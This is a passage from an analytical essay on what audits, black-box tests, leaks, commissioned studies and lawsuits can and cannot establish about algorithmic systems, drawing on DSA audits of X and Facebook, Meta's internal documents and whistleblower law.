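| Assessing how design affects risks | Negative | No opinion | Still investigating |
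| Reducing those risks | Negative | No opinion | Still investigating |
| Explaining the main parameters | Negative | Positive | Not in the decision |
| Protecting minors | Negative | Positive | Not in the decision |

Even where the auditor and the Commission agreed, they had different reasons. Both faulted X on deceptive design, but the auditor, FTI Consulting, objected that X had no established process for finding manipulative features, while the Commission objected to a particular feature, the "verified" checkmark.

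FTI Consulting and the European Commission also disagreed about X's advert library. Platforms must keep a searchable public record of each advert for a year after it last appears, and must provide an API through which other software can fetch the data. FTI Consulting tried the API and got an error message, but still concluded that X complied. The Commission thought that this failed test alone suggested a breach. The Commission's own attempts to use the API also failed. X blamed those failures on a bug, which it said it had fixed on 13 July 2024, the day after the Commission's preliminary findings.

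The Commission had also tried the search tool, which could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time. X made users wait 200 seconds for a report that the Commission obtained in 15 seconds by bypassing the delay.

The strongest evidence came from a black-box test. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the French institute ISC-PIF, had a record of 31,362 adverts shown to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. Bouchaud looked for a random sample of 250 of them in X's library and found 58%. A larger set contained 12,175 adverts from 20 of X's biggest advertisers in France. One advertiser was missing from the library altogether, which left 11,045 adverts from the others, of which Bouchaud found 5,768:

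Without the missing advertiser: 5,768 ÷ 11,045 = 52.2%
With the missing advertiser: 5,768 ÷ 12,175 = 47.4%

X dismissed the problems as isolated incidents and argued that a Mozilla Foundation study had confirmed the library's accuracy. The Commission gave more weight to Bouchaud's study because of its method and large sample. The study's 151 volunteers may not be typical of X's users, but any advert they saw that is missing from the library shows that the library is incomplete. An auditor with inside access could have compared the library with X's own delivery records, which would have covered every advert without the need for volunteers.

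X also relied on its auditor's positive conclusion. The Commission replied that it need not take an audit "at face-value", but it cited two details from the same audit as evidence against X: the failed API test and a remark that the search results were too difficult for an average user. A regulator can therefore use an auditor's observations even if it rejects the auditor's conclusion.

### Data for researchers

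The DSA lets researchers ask a platform for publicly visible data, or apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public. In both cases, they must use the data to study risks to society.

FTI Consulting passed X on access to public data. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* points out that the auditors relied on X's internal processes and that their conclusion directly contradicted the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission objected to X's narrow rules on who could apply, its limits on how much data researchers could have and for how long, and its ban on scraping the site. X argued that it had reasonably balanced access against its own legitimate interests while the EU's detailed rules were still missing.

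The second kind of data is more likely to reveal operating criteria, but neither auditor could test whether X would provide it because X had received no requests for it. FTI Consulting found none by August 2024, and BDO reported none by June 2025. X's "positive" result in 2024 was for being ready to respond to such requests.

X blacked out parts of its risk assessment before publishing it, and the Commission refused to release the full version. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, criticised the Commission for presuming that the document was secret instead of assessing its contents.

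### X's published code

X has also published part of its recommendation code, which the DSA does not require. The release lacked the learned weights, so readers couldn't work out which posts would rank first. X can also change the live system after any release.

Releasing code does not satisfy the DSA's requirement for an explanation, just as handing over an algorithm does not satisfy the EU ruling on credit scores.

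Auditors are well placed to check whether the released code is the code X runs, and whether the criteria X calls most important have the most influence on its rankings. BDO's entry on the main parameters mentions interviews and documentation but no comparison with the code or the weights. Its "positive" conclusion is therefore much stronger evidence that X had written an explanation than that the explanation was accurate.

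### The value of a yearly record

The audits have still caught errors that outsiders would have struggled to find. At Zalando, a fashion retailer, the auditors applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those in its public report. Booking.com had published inaccurate figures on government orders about unsafe or illegal products. LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems behind its figures, so its auditor could not verify the figures. Zornetta takes these cases as proof that published figures can be unreliable even when the law requires companies to publish them. The cases are also a good argument for independent checks. ShotSpotter's commissioned accuracy study counted only the errors that police reported, with no independent check on what officers found.

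Yearly reports also show recurring failures. KPMG (2025) found that the first-round reports mostly had the same structure. It also found that in the following round, 43% of reports were negative on the duty to promptly tell people what was decided about content they had reported and how to challenge the decision, the worst result for any duty. KPMG audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in the system's reputation, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

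Further comparisons are risky because, as Zornetta found, reporting periods and methods differed too much to rank platforms against one another. Wikipedia, for example, met all 77 of its requirements, but its auditor did not use the assurance standard that most of the others followed. Zornetta's table can also mislead, since it shows X with no partial passes although FTI Consulting marked many of X's duties "positive with comments".

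The audit system is new, and better benchmarks could fix some of these problems. But they would not fix the lack of audit opinions on matters the Commission is investigating. An investigation and the appeals that follow can take years, and if auditors keep withholding their opinions for that long, the yearly audit reports will contain no opinion on the most serious disputes.

### Thresholds that the audits disclosed

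The clearest operating criteria in the first round of audits came from Facebook. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, but does not define the word. Holznagel learned from EY's report that Facebook's threshold starts at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours in the country concerned. Facebook also defined a "timely" response to a complaint as one within 72 hours. Holznagel presents both figures as new information and calls the seven-violation threshold surprisingly lenient.

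Reuters learned from a leak how many strikes Meta allowed a small advertiser. The threshold of seven violations for ordinary users is public because EU law required Meta to publish an audit. Both figures come from Facebook's written definitions. EY did not question whether seven was too many, and the figure doesn't show that moderators act on the seventh violation.

FTI Consulting's audit of X found that the platform appeared to treat accounts with many followers or a "verified" mark differently when enforcing its rules, and recommended applying the same process to everyone. X declined, saying that posts from high-follower accounts can spread further and so require "prioritized moderation". It added that paying users are subject to the same rules as others.

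X thus publicly confirmed that follower numbers affect how it moderates. Facebook had not told its own Oversight Board the same about cross-check until the Board asked. However, X gave no follower threshold, and "prioritized" could mean removing a popular account's posts faster or taking more care before removing them.

Surprisingly, X reported no occasion in ten months to suspend people for frequently posting clearly illegal content, and BDO's report lists this duty among the 14 that had not been triggered. X may set its threshold very high, or it may suspend such people under its own rules and not count them, but BDO did not say which.

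## What each kind of evidence can and cannot establish

X's record of no suspensions is hard to interpret on its own, and so is other evidence about algorithmic systems. Test results are usually consistent with more than one decision rule, leakers choose what to leak, and organisations shape the reports they write or pay for.

### Two rules with the same results

Suppose a city checks some applicants for a housing grant before paying them. An outside group learns that the city checks 30% of applicants from the north and 10% from the south. Each district has 1,000 applicants:

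| Applicants | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Moved recently, irregular income | 100 | 50 |
| Moved recently, steady income | 200 | 50 |
| No recent move, irregular income | 200 | 50 |
| No recent move, steady income | 500 | 850 |

The city might be checking everyone who moved recently, or it might be checking everyone with an irregular income:

Recent movers: 100 + 200 = 300 in the north, 50 + 50 = 100 in the south
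Irregular income: 100 + 200 = 300 in the north, 50 + 50 = 100 in the south

Both rules produce the same rates, so better data on the rates would not show which rule is in use. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means the evidence fits several explanations equally well. The two rules still affect different people, since 200 of the 300 northerners picked by one would not be picked by the other. They also need different remedies. If the city stopped asking about recent moves, the gap between the districts would disappear under the first rule and stay the same under the second.

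A tester who can submit invented applications could tell the two rules apart with just one, from a recent mover with a steady income, because the first rule would flag it and the second would not. An auditor with individual records could look at whether the city checked the 250 real applicants who fit that description. Someone with the code could read the condition.

Real systems have many more inputs. With 20 yes-or-no questions there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible applications, and a tester who has tried a thousand cannot exclude a rule that treats some of the others differently. Testers have to assume that the rule is fairly simple, which is safer when a programmer wrote it than when a model learned it. Good test design also helps exclude some explanations, as when the paired adverts on Facebook ruled out the advertiser's targeting as the cause of a skew, though they did not rule out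 every explanation of what the model had reacted to.

Code has the opposite weakness, since it shows the rule but not how many people the rule affects. Someone who knew that the city checked all recent movers would also need to know how many northerners had moved to work out the 30%.

### How limited data can mislead an auditor

An organisation can cooperate with an audit and still supply data too poor to answer the question. *Access Denied* tested this by simulating audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The simulated auditor estimated how differently each model treated different groups, using summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. This is one of the simplest tasks in auditing, but common ways of reducing or anonymising individual records could greatly increase the errors in the estimates.

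As in the advert tests, a small sample can hide a real gap. Say a fraud model wrongly flags 12% of honest women and 8% of honest men. An auditor with records on 10,000 of each would typically find a gap of 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points. If the organisation shared only 200 records for each group, the range would be roughly −2 to 10 points. The auditor would probably have to report no significant difference, even though the model was wrongly flagging women 50% more often than men.

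The organisation could avoid this without releasing anybody's file by publishing four totals: the number of honest men, the number of honest women, and how many of each it flagged. If there were 10,000 honest women, adding random noise of five people either way to protect privacy would move the rate at which they were flagged by only 0.05 percentage points. With summary statistics, though, the auditor has to trust the organisation's arithmetic and cannot look for patterns that the totals leave out, such as the treatment of young women in one district.

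Auditors can also use artificial records that imitate the real ones, and some already do. But the software that generates them can fail to reproduce the records of unusual people, who are more likely to belong to minorities. *Access Denied* also warns that an organisation could release poor data to look transparent while hiding the disparities its system causes.

### What a leaked memo proves

A leak raises a different problem, because somebody picked it for being damaging. Bayes' rule shows how much a document should change a reader's mind. In its odds form:

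odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of seeing the document if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose a newspaper publishes a memo telling an insurer's staff to reject claims from people on short leases without reading them. Before seeing the memo, a reader thought there was a 10% chance that the insurer had such a rule, or odds of 1 to 9. If the rule existed, there might be a 20% chance of a memo like this leaking. If it did not, there might be a 0.1% chance of a forgery or a misread joke appearing instead.

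1/9 × (0.20 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 22

The odds are now 22 to 1 that the rule existed, or about 96%.

The reader may also want to know how often staff used the rule in the memo. Suppose they applied it either to half of all claims or to one in 200, and the reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 on the higher figure. A leaker searching for the worst memo would be almost as likely to find this one in either case, say 20% if the rule was common and 16% if it was rare.

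1/4 × (0.20 ÷ 0.16) ≈ 0.31

That raises the probability from 20% to only 24%. The memo almost proves that the rule existed, but it is very weak evidence of how many people the rule affected.

The result would be very different if an auditor had drawn one claim at random and found that staff had rejected it under the rule. The chance of that is 50% if they applied the rule to half of all claims and 0.5% if they applied it to one in 200:

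1/4 × (0.50 ÷ 0.005) = 25

The probability is now 96%. A single file drawn at random can therefore be better evidence of scale than a spectacular memo, and a random sample of many files would be better still.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure the chance of a leak precisely. The contrast depends on whether the document would have been much harder to find if the rule had been rare, not on the exact figures.

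### Drafts, plans and missing pages

A genuine document may also describe something that never happened. In October 2026, newly unredacted papers from a lawsuit over social media's effects on minors showed that Meta had set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to poor mental health. Law360 reported this in *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

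*Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) reports that one executive hoped to get "Gellman" to write a "take-down piece". This presumably meant the statistician Andrew Gelman, who says nobody at Meta contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a professor who has criticised Haidt's arguments, also says Meta never approached her to shape what she says. The notes establish only the plan, and two denials aren't enough to show that Meta approached nobody. Heer adds that the publicity will make it harder to discuss whether Haidt's research is sound, so readers who assume the plan was carried out can harm people who had no part in it.

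Meta's files also included a plan for an audit, which Egypt Independent reports the company never carried out. Liza Crenshaw, a Meta spokesperson, said the company had done other research on the subject that led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers.

A leaked memo alone doesn't show whether or when its rule was in use. The insurer's memo would look the same if it were a draft that a manager rejected the next day, or if the company dropped the rule a month later. A record of approvals and changes would settle this, but leakers seldom have one. The quickest check is often to ask the organisation which version it used and when, because a specific answer is a claim that others can test.

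Staff may also have removed information before a document reached the people who relied on it. At a federal trial in California, states revealed that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before its chief executive saw it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Law360's *'News To Me'* reports his surprise in court. Anyone who later read the presentation might wrongly conclude that the company did not have the data.

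### Shaping a study before it starts

Organisations can control the research they commission more than they can control a leak, most simply by limiting what the researchers examine. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired an auditing firm that found no bias. But Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) note in *Making Algorithms Public* that HireVue did not let the audit cover its most controversial features, including facial analysis and predictions of job performance.

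Geiger and colleagues compare choosing an audit's scope to testing a coin. Statisticians have found it difficult to make a coin that lands unfairly when tossed, because cheating usually depends on the person tossing it. An audit of the coin alone could therefore be accurate and still miss the cheating.

Researchers can also influence a result through how they design a study. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "design bias". Before collecting any data, researchers must decide whom to study, for how long, what to measure and how strong the evidence must be. Someone who wants a particular finding can make the choices most likely to produce it without faking any data. ShotSpotter's accuracy shows how much one such choice can matter, because it changes enormously with the denominator used.

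If researchers test 20 outcomes at a 5% significance cut-off and there is no real effect, they will still get one false alarm on average (20 × 0.05 = 1). They can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence. Researchers working with Meta made such a correction in studies of Facebook's possible harm to the 2020 US election. One study found that people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Trump, with a p-value of 0.015, which would usually count as significant. The correction raised the p-value to 0.076, so the effect no longer counted as significant.

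Meta had been less strict when looking for benefits in an earlier study of well-being. It accepted p-values below 0.1, a threshold the election result would have met even after correction. This difference is weak evidence of a deliberate double standard, because correcting for many tests is sound practice and different teams with outside partners may have had stricter habits. It more clearly shows why readers should compare a company's standard for finding harm with its standard for finding benefits.

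When measurement starts can matter even more. Twitter, now X, studied whether notes written by users reduced engagement with misleading posts, but it measured the reduction only after a note had appeared. Suppose a post would get 10,000 shares without a note, and it already has 8,000 when someone adds one. If the note halves the remaining 2,000, the company can correctly report a 50% reduction, although total shares fall by only 10%.

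An experiment in which people give up an app for a few weeks may miss harm that builds up over years. Scientists often publish their design in advance to guard against choices that favor the result they want. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that this protects less when a company can first try several designs in private.

### Meta's lawyers and its researchers

The October 2026 documents include unusually direct evidence of people discussing such choices. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Meta researchers who wanted to study young people's mental health with the University of Chicago. They complained that the legal department was trying to "block or redesign" the study, and asked whether lawyers would approve it if it covered only social support and positive outcomes. They also asked whether they were right to think that the lawyers would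 reject any longitudinal study, which follows the same people over time.

A survey that covers only benefits cannot find harm, and a short study is less likely to find gradual changes. The researchers evidently believed that their lawyers wanted such limits, and the messages show that some of Meta's staff were pushing for the more informative version. But O'Connor does not quote the lawyers' answers, and the messages do not establish what a completed study would have found.

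Other documents deal with outside research. *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a plan to work with the National Academies of Sciences. Meta hoped to "get credit" for proposing an assessment and to "greatly shape" its questions. If that failed, the company considered another partner and wanted to make sure nobody evaluated its product features. That last aim is the most damaging because it would have excluded the things Meta could most easily change.

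Staff also compared survey questions and preferred one that asked whether Meta and parents had the same interests, partly because the company's messaging was already known to affect the answers. They were less keen on a question about how effectively Meta solved problems on its platforms, because it presumed that something was wrong. Objecting to a leading question is fair, but choosing a replacement because publicity can improve the score is not.

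Meta had faced a related accusation in November 2025, when a court filing alleged that it had halted a study after finding harm. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed. But KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* also quotes a staff researcher who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Outsiders could judge the study for themselves if Meta published the method and the data.

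O'Connor helped develop the idea of design bias and is a critic of Meta, so the quotations are worth checking against the court file. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), a follow-up by O'Connor and collaborators, found that half of the social media research published in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these papers did not disclose the ties. Papers with ties were also less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. A tie does not make a finding wrong, and the difference in focus may arise because companies prefer to fund people who already study other subjects. But that would still leave fewer studies of how platforms work.

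### Comparisons across many systems

Single cases cannot show which evidence usually leads to change, so *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 systems that critics wanted organisations to abandon. The campaigns against 16 of these systems took place outside the United States. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 by the time of writing.

The researchers built a timeline for each case and found six recurring phases, which could overlap or repeat. Someone discovers a harm, critics gather evidence to diagnose it, they spread the news, they argue with the system's owner, the owner decides what to do, and the system may then be taken out of use. Tests, leaks and records requests are most useful in the first two phases, but in this account evidence is only the start of a campaign.

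In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid. One recipient asked the state to turn it off, and officials could not explain the reductions. The state abandoned the system three years later, after journalists, people who had lost care and their lawyers campaigned against it and a state court invalidated it. By contrast, Jordan was still using Takaful, an algorithm for allocating cash to poor families, when the study came out.

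The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for investigations, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases with a campaign and enough public material to reconstruct events. This would leave out many systems that an organisation quietly kept or dropped. They also suspect that organisations had unpublished reasons for their decisions, such as cost or pressure from shareholders. An investigation that came before a decision did not necessarily cause it.

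Legal cases provide more quantitative evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, and compares their outcomes by whether the challengers had obtained evidence about the system.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success among closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
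| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The six failures with full access were all cases against online platforms, which won because Section 230 shielded them from liability. Evidence could not help in those cases because the law did not recognise the claims. Everyone else with full access and a finished case succeeded.

Stewart says the gap between the success rates of 93% for all cases with access and 9% for those without almost certainly reflects which cases enter the sample. People with strong cases are more likely to find a lawyer who can get the records. His method adds to the bias because he drew on regulators' published actions, including settlements and formal findings, which are mostly successes by regulators who had the power to demand evidence. He also classed borderline cases as having partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim,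 and such challengers would tend to do better anyway. The 9% is based on only 11 finished cases, and it would rise to 64% if all 17 open ones succeeded.

Stewart wants people to have "evidentiary rights" before they go to court, a proposal that does not depend on those percentages. Someone who was refused a loan could change one detail in their application, such as their income, and see whether the answer changed, without learning how the model worked. This test would distinguish between the two rules in the housing-grant example. It would not show whether the lender treated other people differently, so it could supplement an audit but not replace one.

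### Legal protection for people who leak

Leaks depend on employees who may lose their jobs. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, passed in 2019, bars employers from punishing people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including consumer protection, product safety and data protection. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. An employee can report internally or go straight to an authority.

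Going to a newspaper is riskier. The directive protects employees who do so mainly if an earlier report to an authority brought no proper action within three months, or six in some cases. It also protects them if they have good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public, or to expect inaction or retaliation if they report to an authority. The larger gap is that the directive concerns lawbreaking, so someone who reveals a harsh but legal threshold may have no protection, even if the public would want to know about it.

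California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of companies that build the most powerful AI models only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a breach of the act, or a substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally.

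The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or outside auditors. An older California law covers employees in any industry who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager, but it does not generally protect leaks to the press either. Neither law would do much to protect an engineer who told a reporter that a benefits model was legal but inaccurate.

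A dispute at OpenAI shows why the position of outside auditors matters. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR, which had reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents with inside access, reported gaps in coverage. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust".

According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three people it dismissed broke its policies on sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

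An outsider cannot tell who is right without the messages and the policies. Companies need to control some information even when they invite auditors. But an inside-access audit works badly if employees are unsure what they may tell the auditor, and the three researchers said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. A written agreement that lets named staff answer the auditor's questions without further permission would reduce that risk for both sides.

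### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy is justified. The most common argument is that people who know a rule will get round it. Suppose an agency checks every claim above a secret amount somewhere between $0 and $10,000. Someone who could submit unlimited test claims would halve the range each time and find the amount to within a dollar after 14 attempts:

10,000 ÷ 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.61

After five attempts, they would know it only to within about $313. A right to test decisions could therefore come with a limit on the number of tests. Stewart suggests that tests of high-risk systems go through licensed representatives. The risk of gaming is also a weaker reason to withhold past results or a retired system, as with the Swedish and Rotterdam models.

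Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold individual records, since removing names does not reliably prevent others from identifying people, but companies can also use it as an excuse. In 2025, whistleblowers accused Meta of erasing evidence that children using its virtual reality products had been groomed or sexually harmed. Meta pointed to privacy laws that restrict collecting data on children under 13 without a parent's consent. One of the whistleblowers, Jason Sattizahn, told the US Senate that this response was "dishonest, at best" (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). The law may well require a company to delete a child's details, but that does not obviously justify failing to keep a count of the incidents.

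Trade secrets can deserve protection, because a rival with a company's full model could copy years of work. Knowing how often the model wrongly flags women would hardly help a rival do that. An auditor or court that needs the model itself can examine it in private, as the European ruling on credit scores allows.

Companies also fear that people will misunderstand their research. A senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal because a famous leak had shown that it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" by outsiders, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Kentucky's misleading arithmetic about TikTok suggests that this fear has some basis, but publishing the whole study would address it better than withholding it.

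The threat of exposure can also change what staff write down. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to re-examine 300 documents it had withheld as confidential legal communications. Opposing lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that they cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege.

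Some evidence may never exist, because a company that doesn't research its products' harms has no findings to leak. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that during the uproar over Haugen's leak in September 2021, Zuckerberg asked senior managers whether Meta should stop researching its products' harm to mental health. Requiring every large platform to measure the same harms and publish the results would remove the advantage of not doing the research.
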